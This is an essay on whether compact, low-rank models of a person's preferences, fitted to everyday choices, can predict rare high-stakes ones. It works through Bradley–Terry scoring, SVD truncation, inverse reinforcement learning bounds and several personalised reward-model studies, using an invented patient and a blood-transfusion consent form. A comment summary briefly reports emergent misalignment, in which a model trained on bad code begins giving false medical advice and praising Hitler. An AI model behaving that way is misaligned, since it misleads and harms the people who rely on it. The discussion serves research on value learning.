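# Whether a few-factor model of a person's preferences predicts rare high-stakes choices

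## The inference from everyday fit to high-stakes prediction

A compact value model is a statistical model that predicts a person's choices from how much weight they give to a few considerations, such as price, comfort or speed. Economists and market researchers have fitted such models for decades, and AI developers use similar ones to represent what people want from an AI system. The models often fit well, and researchers often report that a handful of considerations accounts for most of the variation in human preference data. Some writers infer that an AI assistant needs only a compact model of what its user values.

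Nearly all of the data behind these findings come from everyday choices, which are frequent and where a wrong prediction does little harm and the person can correct it. An assistant will sometimes face a high-stakes choice, where a wrong prediction could seriously harm its principal (the person on whose behalf it acts) or lead to a result nobody can undo. Because high-stakes choices are rare, a model can get every one of them wrong and still have an excellent overall record. It is therefore unclear how far a good record on everyday choices justifies trusting the model with high-stakes ones.

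### Anna and the admission form

Anna is an invented principal whose assistant has a log of 10,000 choices she made over two years. It correctly predicts 97% of her new choices, such as which train she takes, which groceries she buys, and which invitations she turns down. Anna is also one of Jehovah's Witnesses and would refuse a blood transfusion even if she were likely to die without it. She has never been seriously ill, so the log contains no choices about transfusions.

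Anna now needs an operation. The assistant books it, and the hospital's online admission form has a box for consent to blood products. The form looks much like the hundreds of others it has filled in. Everything in the log supports ticking the box, since Anna takes the drugs her doctor prescribes and usually picks the safer of two options.

A capable assistant could infer Anna's religion from traces in a real log, such as meetings in the calendar and no birthday presents, and look up the doctrine, but this would have worked better before 18 September 2026. On that day Jehovah's Witnesses, in *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*, kept their position on whole blood but left the decision about its main components to each member. The change covers plasma, platelets, and red and white cells, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Jehovah's Witnesses ease blood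 policy but maintain ban on whole-blood transfusions* (2026). It matters for the form because hospitals mostly transfuse components. Suppose Anna would refuse red cells and her sister, also a Witness, would accept them. Their calendars may be identical, but if the assistant gave the same answer for both, it would either violate a belief Anna would die for by ticking the box or risk her sister's life by leaving it blank.

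An assistant can now make choices like this. As of December 2026, a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription includes Dots, agents that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI says in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that Dots "learn what matters to you", although in the company's example of a refund request, the agent waits for the user's approval. OpenAI monitors such agents with an evaluation called LifeVal, and the three tasks Forlini lists from it are everyday ones: booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists.

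### Tables, factors and scores

A small table is enough to explain most of the technical vocabulary. It has a row for each of four people and a column for each option. Each cell holds a score for how much that person likes that option, relative to the average of the four people.

| | Coach ticket | Cheap hotel | Taxi | Grand hotel | Birthday cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 4 | −2 | −4 | −1 |
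| Ben | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Carla | −1 | −2 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Dev | −2 | −4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

A *factor* is a direction along which options differ and to which people give different weights. Modellers find factors in the data or name them in advance. Only thrift affects the scores in the first four columns. The four options have thrift values of 1, 2, −1 and −2. Multiplying these by Anna's thrift weight of 2 gives her scores of 2, 4, −2 and −4. Ben's weight is 1, Carla's is −1 and Dev's is −2.

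The *rank* of a table is the number of independent factors needed to reproduce it. The first four columns have rank 1. No multiple of the thrift weights gives the cake column, so the whole table has rank 2.

*Variance explained* is the share of the variation that the kept factors reproduce. The squared scores add up to 100 across the first four columns and 10 for cake, so thrift alone explains 100 of 110, or 91%.

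*Truncation* means keeping the factors that account for most of the variation and dropping the rest. In this example, truncation keeps thrift and drops cake. (A later section covers singular value decomposition, the standard way to find and rank the factors.) The *residual* is what remains after subtracting the kept factors. It usually mixes noise with real but unusual values, and the numbers alone are not enough to tell them apart. Suppose Carla scores cake at −2 because she is on a diet this month, and Anna scores it at −1 because her religion does not celebrate birthdays. Anna's score is smaller in magnitude, but it is the only trace of her religion in the table, and truncation removes it.

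People rarely hand over scores. They make choices, and the modeller has to work back from the choices to the scores. The usual link is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which turns a difference in score into a probability of choice:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two options. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Ben, who scores the coach at 1 and the taxi at −1, therefore takes the coach 88% of the time, and Anna takes it 98% of the time. The Bradley–Terry probability never reaches 100%. Representing someone who refuses an option all but one time in a thousand requires a gap of about 7.

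A *reward model* is trained on human comparisons to score how much people would like an AI system's output. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick one, and training adjusts the scores until the Bradley–Terry probabilities match the picks as closely as possible. If 73 raters in 100 prefer the first answer, its score should end up about 1 point higher. The same method works on the choices of a single principal. The usual check is *held-out accuracy*, the share of choices not used for fitting that the model predicts correctly. Anna's 97 in 100 is a held-out accuracy.

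### The case for a low-dimensional bottleneck

The forum essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that values have to be compact for anyone to learn them. It responds to the common worry that human values are complicated and inconsistent. Even if values were coherent, explicit and stable, learning them from behaviour would take an unreasonable amount of data if they were spread over a great many independent dimensions. On this account, evolution compressed motivation into a few narrow channels so that tiny genetic changes could alter behaviour locally. Compression loses detail, so we would expect values to be inconsistent, but it also leaves few dimensions, which may make them learnable.

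For the amount of data, the essay's author borrows a result from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They studied a program that watches an expert perform a task and tries to do as well, without knowing the reward that the expert is pursuing. They assumed that the reward in any situation is a weighted sum of k known features. For a driver, the features might include the lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something. With probability at least 1 − δ, the program's expected total reward falls no more than ε short of the expert's, provided that the number m of demonstrations satisfies

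m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

The discount factor γ sets how far ahead rewards count: about ten steps at 0.9 and about a hundred at 0.99. The essay's author takes ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 and compares 10 value dimensions with 1,000. The formula then gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| | 10 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

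The ratio is about 177 in both rows; the author gives it as "about 200". The author writes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes 20 billion samples.

The essay also makes a testable prediction. If a person's values have about 10 dimensions, a model fitted to N of their pairwise comparisons should get better at predicting their other choices quickly at first and then level off, with the bend near N = 150. At ten seconds each, 150 comparisons would take Anna under half an hour. Needing so little data is a strong practical point in favour of compact models, because an assistant with one principal never has much. A model with 1,000 free weights fitted to 150 comparisons would mostly fit noise, and could easily predict Anna's next grocery order worse than a model with 10 weights. The essay also cites published findings of low rank in reward models and language models, which the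 next section examines.

After a few hours' work, the author claims confidence in the direction of the argument but none in the numbers. That seems about right, and the numbers are weaker evidence than the essay suggests. Abbeel and Ng proved that m demonstrations are enough, not that fewer would fail, so the formula cannot show that anyone *needs* 20 billion. In their own test on a simulated grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99, the formula with the essay's ε and δ gives about a billion demonstrations, but the program performed nearly as well as the expert after only a few.

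The choice of ε also inflates the figures. The essay describes 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but total reward in the theorem can reach 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, so 0.1 is a tolerance of 1% in the first case and 0.1% in the second. If ε is set to a tenth of the maximum total reward, the formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations for 10 dimensions and 2.1 million for 1,000, whatever the horizon.

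Neither correction changes the ratio, but a later proof does. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire derived a bound for a similar program in which the number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of k. With the essay's settings, γ = 0.9 and no other sources of error, the bound is about 1.1 million demonstrations for 10 dimensions and 1.9 million for 1,000. They believe that the same analysis covers Abbeel and Ng's program. If so, the saving falls from 200-fold to less than twofold. Fewer dimensions still never require more data, but the claim that high-dimensional values would be unlearnable loses its main numerical support.

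All of these bounds take the list of features as given, and for Anna this matters more than the number of samples. In one experiment, Abbeel and Ng gave their program two minutes of careful driving in a simulator. The car hit nothing during the demonstration, but the program still learned a negative weight for collisions. This was possible because the researchers had included collisions in the feature list, and because the simulated car was faster than all the other traffic, so the driver had to keep steering around it. Anna's log has no feature for blood and no occasion on which she avoided it, and more grocery orders would not supply either.

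### What "few dimensions" can mean

The comments on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* show that the claim is ambiguous. One commenter cites work on emergent misalignment as further evidence. In that work, a language model trained to write bad code also starts giving false medical advice and supporting Hitler, and one or a few directions in the model's internal activations often control the whole change. The commenter infers that a very small subspace underlies the model's understanding of morality.

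Another commenter replies that a concept isn't simple just because a model represents it with a single direction. The model probably has only one direction, or a very few, for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one 16-bit number, because the number is useful only to a system that already has the concept of an elephant.

The first commenter admits to having been "a bit glib" and restates the claim. If we scored every possible action for goodness and looked for the factors behind the scores, the commenter would expect a few components, probably fewer than ten, to explain most of the variance, and doubts that explaining, say, 95% would take many.

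The 95% claim and the elephant reply can both be right. The first is about how many numbers it takes to place an action on existing scales, and the second is about how much one must know to build those scales. A single weight might well capture how strongly Anna objects to blood. To use that weight, the assistant would still have to know which of red cells, plasma and platelets she counts as blood, and the doctrine has not settled that question since September 2026. The 95% figure also depends on which actions are in the table and how often each appears. A transfusion that appears once among 10,000 purchases contributes almost nothing to the variance unless its score is enormous.

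Another objection in the comments is to the evolutionary part of the argument. Even if the brain's built-in reward signals are fairly simple, a person's values also depend on all of their experience, which is complicated. Anna's refusal fits this objection well, because she learned it from a religious community, and the limited information carried by genes does not include a rule about red cells.

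### The inference in steps

People who trust a model to predict high-stakes choices because it fits everyday choices well are relying on the six steps below. They usually state only the first and last, but the conclusion does not follow without the other four.

1. A compact value model predicts nearly all of the principal's everyday choices.
2. *Unstated:* the rare, high-stakes choices depend on the factors that the model kept.
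3. *Unstated:* the principal combines those factors by the same rule when much is at stake.
4. *Unstated:* the principal's weights on the factors stay the same.
5. *Unstated:* the model's remaining errors are cheap.
6. Therefore the assistant can rely on the model for high-stakes choices.

Step 2 is more plausible than Anna's case makes it look. If she has to choose between two surgeons, the decision probably depends on waiting time, distance, cost and safety record, and her log has plenty of evidence about her preferences on all four. Many serious decisions involve the same considerations as ordinary ones, with more at stake. The transfusion decision is different because it depends on something her everyday choices never involved.

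Adding a factor for blood would not be enough if step 3 fails. The thrift table and most models like it are compensatory, meaning that enough of one good always makes up for a shortfall in another. Such a model therefore implies that some improvement in Anna's chance of survival would outweigh her objection to blood. Anna would say that no improvement does. Her refusal reflects a protected value, which its holder will not trade for any amount of other goods.

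As for step 4, a person who pays a little extra for safety on a train may weigh safety differently in a hospital bed. Some people have no settled weight until someone asks, and then form a preference while answering, influenced by how the question is asked. Psychologists call this preference construction.

Step 5 concerns regret, the value lost by acting on the model instead of on the person's true preferences. When a model predicts 97% of choices correctly, its errors are only a nuisance if they all concern trains, but one of them could be on the admission form. Abbeel and Ng allow for a reward that their features cannot fully express. Their limit on the resulting loss depends on the maximum size of the missing part rather than its average size.

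The sections that follow test these steps in turn, starting with what the reported fit in step 1 measures.

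## What a reported fit measures

Step 1 of the inference is that a compact value model predicts nearly all of a person's everyday choices. Researchers usually support this with a percentage, saying that a few factors "explain" or "capture" that much of people's preferences. The percentage can be any of at least four different quantities.

| Reported figure | Percentage of what | What the model can lack even at 99% |
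|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | The squared variation in a table of scores | A value that few people hold or that affects few options |
| Coverage | A list of reasons for choosing | Any reason that is not on the list |
| Share of predictive gain | The improvement over guessing that a stronger model achieves | Anything the stronger model also misses |
| Held-out accuracy | Choices set aside from the fitting | A value that decides only rare choices |

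Thrift explained 91% of the variance in the table of four people, and Anna's assistant had a held-out accuracy of 97%, but neither number can be converted into the other.

What a model's accuracy means also depends on how well a trivial method would do. Suppose Anna picks her usual train, shop and brand 95% of the time. A rule that always predicts the usual option then scores 95%, and a model that scores 97% is only two points better. When people compare two unfamiliar answers from a chatbot, there is no usual option, and guessing scores 50%.

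The best achievable score is normally below 100%, because people sometimes answer the same question differently on different days. A model that gets 67% of comparisons right might be close to that limit or far from it. No method can detect that a person holds a value if that value never affected the choices in the data.

### Coverage: 21 kinds of reason

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) report in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* that 21 categories capture more than 89% of "preference variation across individuals", a figure that supports compact models. Their data come from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two language models and vote for one. After dropping ties, non-English conversations and conversations with more than one turn, they had 18,319 comparisons.

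The votes came without reasons, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, supply them. Given each pair of answers and the user's choice, it listed preferences that could explain the choice. This gave 4,469 distinct reasons, such as "Effective Hook" and "Simplicity of Language". GPT-4o then sorted the reasons into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons.

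The 89% is the share of the 4,469 reasons that belong to those 21 categories. (A caption describes it as a share of the dataset instead.) It measures coverage and gives little information about how individuals differ, because the procedure pools all the comparisons without tracking who made them. Two users could produce the same list of reasons whether their tastes were identical or opposite.

The threshold also removes rare reasons by design. One per cent of 18,319 comparisons is about 183, so a category behind 150 choices would be removed, however strongly those users felt. In Anna's log of 10,000 choices, a reason would have to appear 100 times to meet the threshold, and her refusal of blood would appear once, even if the log included her operation.

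Vodrahalli and colleagues checked GPT-4o's reasons with 50 raters recruited online, giving each rater 20 comparisons. The raters saw which answer an earlier user had preferred and chose likely explanations from six options. These were GPT-4o's reason for that comparison, four reasons sampled from wider pools, and "other reason(s)". Raters chose GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" 8.35% of the time. The authors conclude that the 21 categories cover over 90% of real human preferences.

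This is good evidence that GPT-4o's reasons are plausible, but weaker evidence of coverage, because the raters were guessing a stranger's motives from five ready-made explanations. "Other" would seem right only if they thought of another explanation themselves.

The categories are still useful for their original purpose. Clarity appears in 48% of the comparisons, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%, and a developer who wants better answers to ordinary questions should probably start there. But the authors attribute the ranking partly to their source, Chatbot Arena, which leans towards technical questions and included many weak models. Clarity will decide many votes when one of the two answers is often muddled.

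### Share of a stronger model's gain

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, measured fit by how well a model predicted choices between two answers. They took seven datasets of such choices and removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as maths problems. For each pair, they computed the difference between the two answers' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then described each difference using 32 features, of which about four were active in a typical pair. A language model put the features into words, for example "uses emojis" or "refuses user's request". Finally, a logistic regression predicted the choice from the features.

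The measure of success is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It compares a random pair of answers in which the rater chose the first with a random pair in which the rater chose the second. The AUC is the probability that the model gave the first answer better odds in the pair where the rater chose it than in the other pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The features reached an average AUC of 0.672. To estimate the best possible result, Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the same data, and it reached 0.766. Guessing gives 0.5, so the features achieved about 65% of the reward model's gain over guessing (0.172 out of 0.266). The researchers report 67%, presumably because they averaged the ratios of the separate datasets. The features also achieved 84% of the gain from the full embeddings, so most of the shortfall from the reward model came from using embeddings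 rather than from reducing them to a few features.

This is an impressive result for about four active features per comparison. It supports compact models better than the 89% does, because it comes with both a floor and a ceiling. But the ceiling is the reward model, which was fitted to the same choices. If the reward model doesn't capture a value that decided three comparisons in 100,000, the features could match it perfectly and still miss that value.

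One of the seven datasets, Community Alignment, includes some annotators' own explanations of their choices. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 comparisons and had a language model judge whether any of the four active features matched the explanation. At least one did in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. About 40% of explanations had no match, surely in part because explanations are often brief and people are not good at describing why they chose something. Even so, that is far more than the 8.35% who chose "other" from a menu. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but the gap is a reason to suspect that menus make coverage look better than it is.

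### Values the data could not reveal

Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's *measurable* preferences, which are the ways in which paired answers differ, from its *expressed* preferences, which are the differences that predict which answer people chose. If every pair contains two secular answers or two traditional ones, the raters may care a great deal about religion without their choices showing it.

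PRISM and Community Alignment, two of the datasets in the study, show how much this depends on who or what wrote the answers. Both projects asked annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 language models, and these differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with "diverse values", and these differed in content. Emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's win rate among Community Alignment's annotators by 34 percentage points. This dislike would be hard to discover from PRISM, however many people rated its answers.

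Pooling datasets can also hide a preference. In votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points. In another dataset, HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request instead lowered the win rate by 14 points. A model fitted to both datasets with a single weight for refusal would misrepresent both groups of raters and might make refusal look almost irrelevant.

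Anna's objection to blood is unmeasurable in this sense, and its absence from her log doesn't mean that its weight is small. But most fitting methods keep weights near zero unless the data support a different value, so a feature for blood added to her model would get a weight of about zero. Nothing in the output would distinguish this from a weight of zero for a brand of soap that Anna has bought and ignored a hundred times.

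### How a personal model is fitted

The two studies above mostly describe people in aggregate, but an assistant needs Anna's own weights. Several groups have built low-rank reward models for this purpose, including *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025).

1. Imagine a table with a row for each person and a column for each possible answer to each possible prompt. Assume that it has low rank, so that every row is a weighted sum of a few shared rows.
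2. The table has far too many columns to write out, so replace the shared rows with a formula. A pretrained reward model turns any prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers, and a learned matrix turns these into a few *basis scores*.
3. Give each person one weight per basis score. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A person's score for an answer is the weighted sum of its basis scores.
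4. Adjust the matrix and everyone's weights together until the Bradley–Terry probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.
5. For a new person, freeze the matrix and fit only the weights, using a handful of comparisons.

Suppose there are two basis scores, which happen to track detail and warmth. One answer scores 3 for detail and 1 for warmth, and another scores 1 and 2. Anna gives detail a weight of 0.8 and warmth a weight of 0.2, so she values the answers at 2.6 and 1.2 and picks the first one 80% of the time. Ben has the same weights reversed and picks the first one 40% of the time.

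The fifth step makes the approach attractive, because the assistant only has to learn a few numbers about Anna. But the frozen basis scores limit what it can learn, just as the fixed list of features did for Abbeel and Ng's program.

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) use a similar model but start from a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers. They use singular value decomposition to get a first guess at the factors, then refine it as in step 4. Their system also picks the most informative questions for each new user, so that 10 to 20 answers from the user are enough to estimate the weights. When they allowed 40 answers per person on PRISM, using more than six factors brought little improvement.

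However, the six factors come partly from simulated choices. The PRISM project's data collection kept participants from judging the same prompts, and without overlap the data can't determine the number of factors. For example, if a table of participants and prompts has only one judgement per prompt, a single factor can reproduce it perfectly, with every participant given a weight of 1 and each prompt given the value of its one judgement. Shenfeld and colleagues call the learning problem "ill-posed" for most existing datasets. They filled the gaps by having language models play the participants, which gave 50 judgements per prompt. The number six therefore largely reflects how language models imitate PRISM's participants.

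They also ran a small test with 28 human volunteers. Each volunteer first compared 15 pairs of answers, from which the system learned that person's weights. Each then chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a personalised one in 15 more pairs. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Although the factors came entirely from simulated users, they helped real ones, at least with ordinary chatbot prompts.

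In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyse pairs of answers rather than a table of people. They take the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and the rejected answer in 550,000 comparisons, and find the directions along which these differences vary most, called principal components. These components describe how texts differ, and people may not differ along the same lines. To adapt to a new criterion, such as humour, the method reweights the top 100 components using five examples. On one benchmark this raised accuracy from 71.4% to 90.0%, but 100 random directions, reweighted in the same way, reached 84.8%. This suggests that about 70% of the gain came from having many directions to choose from, although with a larger base model the best set of random directions accounted for only about a third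 of the gain. Performance kept improving up to about 100 components, which is far fewer than 2,048 but more than a handful.

In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe each person as a mixture of a few prototypes. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of real people's choices between generated images, their model beat the previous best with just one prototype. They suggest that the choices reflect the strict rubrics the dataset's creators gave annotators, so they do not take the result as evidence that people have the same taste in pictures. They also point out that their model cannot represent anyone whose preferences are not a mixture of its prototypes.

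The table below gives accuracies for one model shared by everybody and for a personalised model.

| Method and data | Source of the preferences | Shared | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe on PersonalLLM | Simulated users, each a mixture of 10 reward models | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| PAL on Reddit summaries | A planted rule: some users prefer long summaries, others short ones | 55.4% | 91.6% |
| Principal components on RPR | Five named criteria, such as humour | 71.4% | 90.0% |
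| LoRe on Reddit summaries | 40 human annotators | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| LoRe on PRISM | 1,286 human participants | 62.5% | 71.0% |

The simulated users in the first row are low-rank by construction, because a population of mixtures of 10 reward models has at most 10 factors. The planted rule in the second row has one factor. High accuracy in these two rows shows that the fitting works, but not how many factors real people need. The gains for individual human raters are 2.8 and 8.5 points, and the larger gain has since come into doubt.

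Collecting more choices from the same people would only partly help. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, study the same kind of model and prove a limit on how far its error in the training data can differ from its error in the whole population. For m raters who each judge n pairs, when m is large, the limit is roughly

√(2g(W/n + B)/m)

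Here W is how much the error varies from choice to choice within a typical person, B is how much the average error varies between people, and g depends only on the confidence level. Increasing n shrinks the first term but not the B term, which shrinks only with more raters. A million extra comparisons from people who accept transfusions would give the model no more information about people who refuse them.

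### Do the personal weights predict anything?

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this directly. They split each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

After fitting the model, they set every deviation δ_u to zero and checked how much worse the model predicted held-out choices. For 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, accuracy changed by 0.07 percentage points, which is well within the noise. The result was the same when they removed the penalty on large deviations and when they looked only at the people with the most data. They found no reliable gain on PRISM either.

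For 60 people who were not in the model's training data, personal weights fitted to five comparisons were 65.4% accurate, while the shared weights were 66.6% accurate. Even with 50 comparisons, the personal weights reached only 66.1%.

These results conflict with LoRe's published gain on PRISM, and Eldagla and colleagues found a likely explanation in its released code. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so rejected answers reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. The model could use this punctuation to pick the chosen answer, even in held-out pairs, because they were formatted the same way. Correcting the error lowered held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model that LoRe builds on. Eldagla and colleagues report that private correspondence with the LoRe team indicates that the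 bug affected the published accuracies, but it is unclear by how much, since the published figure for PRISM was 71%, not 98%.

On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it was fitted to and 61% of the held-out ones. It did best with a single basis score, which gave it little capacity to memorise. This supports the earlier argument for compact models when data are scarce.

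A finding of no benefit could just mean that the method cannot detect personal differences, so the researchers tested it on differences they had planted. They created 60 artificial users with conflicting tastes, who disagreed about which answer was better in 37% of the distinct pairs. A single direction shared by all users predicted 52% of held-out choices, while directions fitted to each user predicted 91%. The researchers also planted a preference in PRISM's real embeddings, with one group of users for it and another against. With 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

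If PRISM's participants had divided into groups over something the embeddings represent well, the method would probably have found those groups. But the result does not show that the participants' values are alike. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their method could have missed preferences that were weaker or encoded differently, and even among the artificial users it matched only about half to the right taste. Movva and colleagues used the same Community Alignment data with features that people can interpret, and they report that personal weights did improve prediction. The lack of benefit may therefore be due more to the representation than to the people.

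The result suggests that one shared direction is enough for comparing chatbot answers, which an advocate of compact models could reasonably welcome. It is not reassuring for Anna, because the shared direction gets about a third of Community Alignment's held-out comparisons wrong, and a model that relies on what most people prefer would tick the box on the admission form.

### Why large tables look low-rank anyway

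Even if a future study avoided all of these problems, with thousands of real people judging the same options and no bugs in the code, finding that a few factors reproduce the table closely would not imply that people have few values. *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?* (Udell and Townsend, 2017) explains why.

Udell and Townsend assume that each person and each option has a list of hidden traits, possibly thousands of entries long, and that the score is a smooth function of the two lists. They prove that for a table with m rows and n columns, some table with a rank of order log(m + n) matches every cell to within a fixed error. Going from a thousand people and a thousand options to a million of each multiplies the number of cells by a million but only about doubles the logarithm. They call this "bad news for those who attempt to find meaning in low rank structure". A table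 of film ratings could have low rank even if no small set of genres determined the ratings.

The proof relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Under this lemma, n points in a space with any number of dimensions can be mapped into about 8 log(n)/ε² dimensions while every distance between them stays nearly the same, within a tolerance set by ε. If people and options are points, and scores depend on how the points are arranged, a few dimensions can replace very many.

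Udell and Townsend also prove a version that holds for any square table. For a table X with n rows and n columns, a rank of

r = 72 log(2n + 1)/ε²

is enough to get every cell right to within ε times the table's largest singular value. Imagine a million people, each of whom loves one thing that nobody else cares about. The table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, its largest singular value is 1, and it takes a million factors to reproduce it exactly. If an error of 0.1 per cell is acceptable, about 104,000 factors will do.

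That example also shows that the general theorem explains little in practice. At an error of 0.1, the formula gives a rank smaller than the number of rows only when there are more than about 87,000 rows, so it cannot account for six factors in a table of 1,500 people. A model can also be close in every cell and still explain little of the variance. In the table of a million private passions, no set of 104,000 factors explains more than about 10% of the variance. Udell and Townsend have shown that low rank does not imply few values, but they have not shown that the low ranks in preference studies are a mathematical artefact.

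A later paper, *When big data actually are low-rank* (2024), disputes how broadly their main result applies. It identifies "several misconceptions" about the claim that the rank grows only with log(n), regardless of the number of hidden traits. The result seems safest for narrower classes of function, such as those that depend only on an inner product, which multiplies each of the person's traits by the option's matching trait and adds up the products.

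This narrower case applies here because the personal reward models of Bose, Shenfeld and their colleagues score options with inner products, and the Bradley–Terry formula is a smooth function of the difference between two such scores. A large enough table of choice probabilities could therefore look low-rank even if thousands of separate considerations went into the choices.

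## What truncation leaves out

Whether truncation is safe depends on what it drops. Step 2 of the inference assumes that the dropped part contains nothing relevant to rare, high-stakes choices, but the usual procedure doesn't check this assumption.

### How singular value decomposition ranks factors

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a table into factors and puts them in order of size. It works as follows.

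1. Give each person one weight and each option one value, and multiply them to get a table of rank 1. Choose the weights and values so that this table is as close as possible to the data. "Close" means that the squared differences, added up over all the cells, are as small as possible.
2. Subtract this table from the data and repeat step 1 on what remains. Continue until nothing is left.
3. Rescale each factor's weights so that their squares add up to 1, and do the same with its values. The number needed to make up for the rescaling is the factor's *singular value*. Its square is the amount of squared variation that the factor accounts for.

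In the earlier table of four people, the thrift weights are 2, 1, −1 and −2, and their squares add up to 10. The squares of the options' thrift values also add up to 10. Thrift therefore has a singular value of √10 × √10 = 10 and accounts for 10² = 100 units of squared variation. The cake factor has a singular value of √10, or about 3.2, and accounts for the other 10 units.

In 1936 Carl Eckart and Gale Young published the theorem that justifies truncation. Keeping the k largest factors gives a table of rank k with the smallest possible total squared error, which equals the sum of the squared singular values of the dropped factors. Keeping only thrift leaves an error of 10, the smallest possible with one factor.

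The theorem concerns the total error and gives little protection to any one cell. It guarantees only that no cell is wrong by more than the largest dropped singular value. In the small table this limit is 3.2, on scores that run from −4 to 4. In large tables the limit is usually useless, because singular values grow with the size of the table while the scores stay in the same range. Truncation can put all of its error in a few cells if that keeps the total low.

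### A consideration that arises once in 1,000 choices

Suppose Ben's everyday choices depend on price and comfort. The difference in score between his options has a variance of 13, with 9 from price and 4 from comfort. Ben also has a severe peanut allergy, which lowers the score of any dish with peanuts by 20. One choice in 1,000 involves such a dish.

A consideration worth S units that arises with probability p adds p(1 − p)S² to the variance. The peanut allergy, worth 20 units and relevant to one choice in 1,000, adds 0.001 × 0.999 × 400, or about 0.4. A model that omits it still explains 13 of the total variance of 13.4, or 97%. But when a choice does involve peanuts, the model is wrong by 20 units, more than five times the typical everyday difference of 3.6.

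Truncation does not necessarily drop what matters most. The formula squares the stakes, so if the allergy is worth 100 units instead of 20, its variance rises 25-fold to about 10. The allergy then accounts for 43% of the total variance and overtakes price as the largest factor. The table gives the share of variance for other cases.

| How often it arises | Worth 20 units | Worth 100 units | Worth 500 units |
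|---|---|---|---|
| 1 choice in 1,000 | 3% | 43% | 95% |
| 1 choice in 10,000 | 0.3% | 7% | 66% |

This is a good argument for compact models. If the data recorded how much was at stake, truncation would keep a serious enough consideration even if it were very rare.

Preference data rarely record how bad an outcome would be, because most datasets contain yes/no choices or ratings on a short scale. Suppose Ben's log stores each choice as 1 or −1, and his allergy to one dish reverses the answer that price and comfort would have predicted. The reversed entry differs from the prediction by 2, so the squared error is 4. The squares of 1,000 entries sum to 1,000, so this error is 0.4% of the total, whether the dish would give him a rash or kill him. A five-star scale has the same problem, because a fatal dish and a bland one can both get one star, the lowest rating.

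Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the choices does not recover the stakes. With a gap of 20 units, Ben would pick the peanut dish about once in 485 million choices, and with a gap of 100 he would effectively never pick it. No log of choices is long enough to distinguish the two gaps. The stakes are therefore missing from the data even before truncation, and choosing the rank more carefully cannot restore them. Amounts of money are a partial exception, because what someone pays for insurance, for example, partly reveals how much they fear the loss.

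### Five people who disagree about four questions

A value can also be rare because few people hold it. Imagine 1,000 people answering 1,000 yes/no questions, with the answers stored as 1 and −1. One factor determines every answer, except that five people give the opposite answer to four questions about blood.

Each reversed answer differs from the prediction by 2, so the 20 reversed answers account for 80 of the table's one million units of squared variation, or 0.008%. A one-factor model explains the other 99.992% but gets all four questions wrong for all five people.

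In a table without noise, SVD would at least list the block as a second factor, with a singular value of √80, or about 8.9. Real people make slips. If everyone gives the wrong answer to about 7% of questions, the noise in each cell has a standard deviation of 0.5. In a table with n rows and n columns, SVD can detect a pattern only if its singular value is above roughly the noise's standard deviation times √n. Here this threshold is 0.5 × √1,000, or about 15.8. Below it, the factors that SVD returns have almost nothing to do with the pattern. The slips also blur the block itself and lower its singular value to about 7.7, so it would have to be about four times as large before SVD could begin to pick it up. (The noise alone produces singular values of up to about 31.6. As a limit on the error in a cell that can only be 1 or −1, that is no limit at all.)

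A better search method would not help much. Slips account for about 67,000 wrong answers, and the real disagreement accounts for 20. There are so many ways to pick five people and four questions that slips alone would produce, on average, about one block with all 20 answers reversed. Finding such a block would therefore be no good reason to think the disagreement was real.

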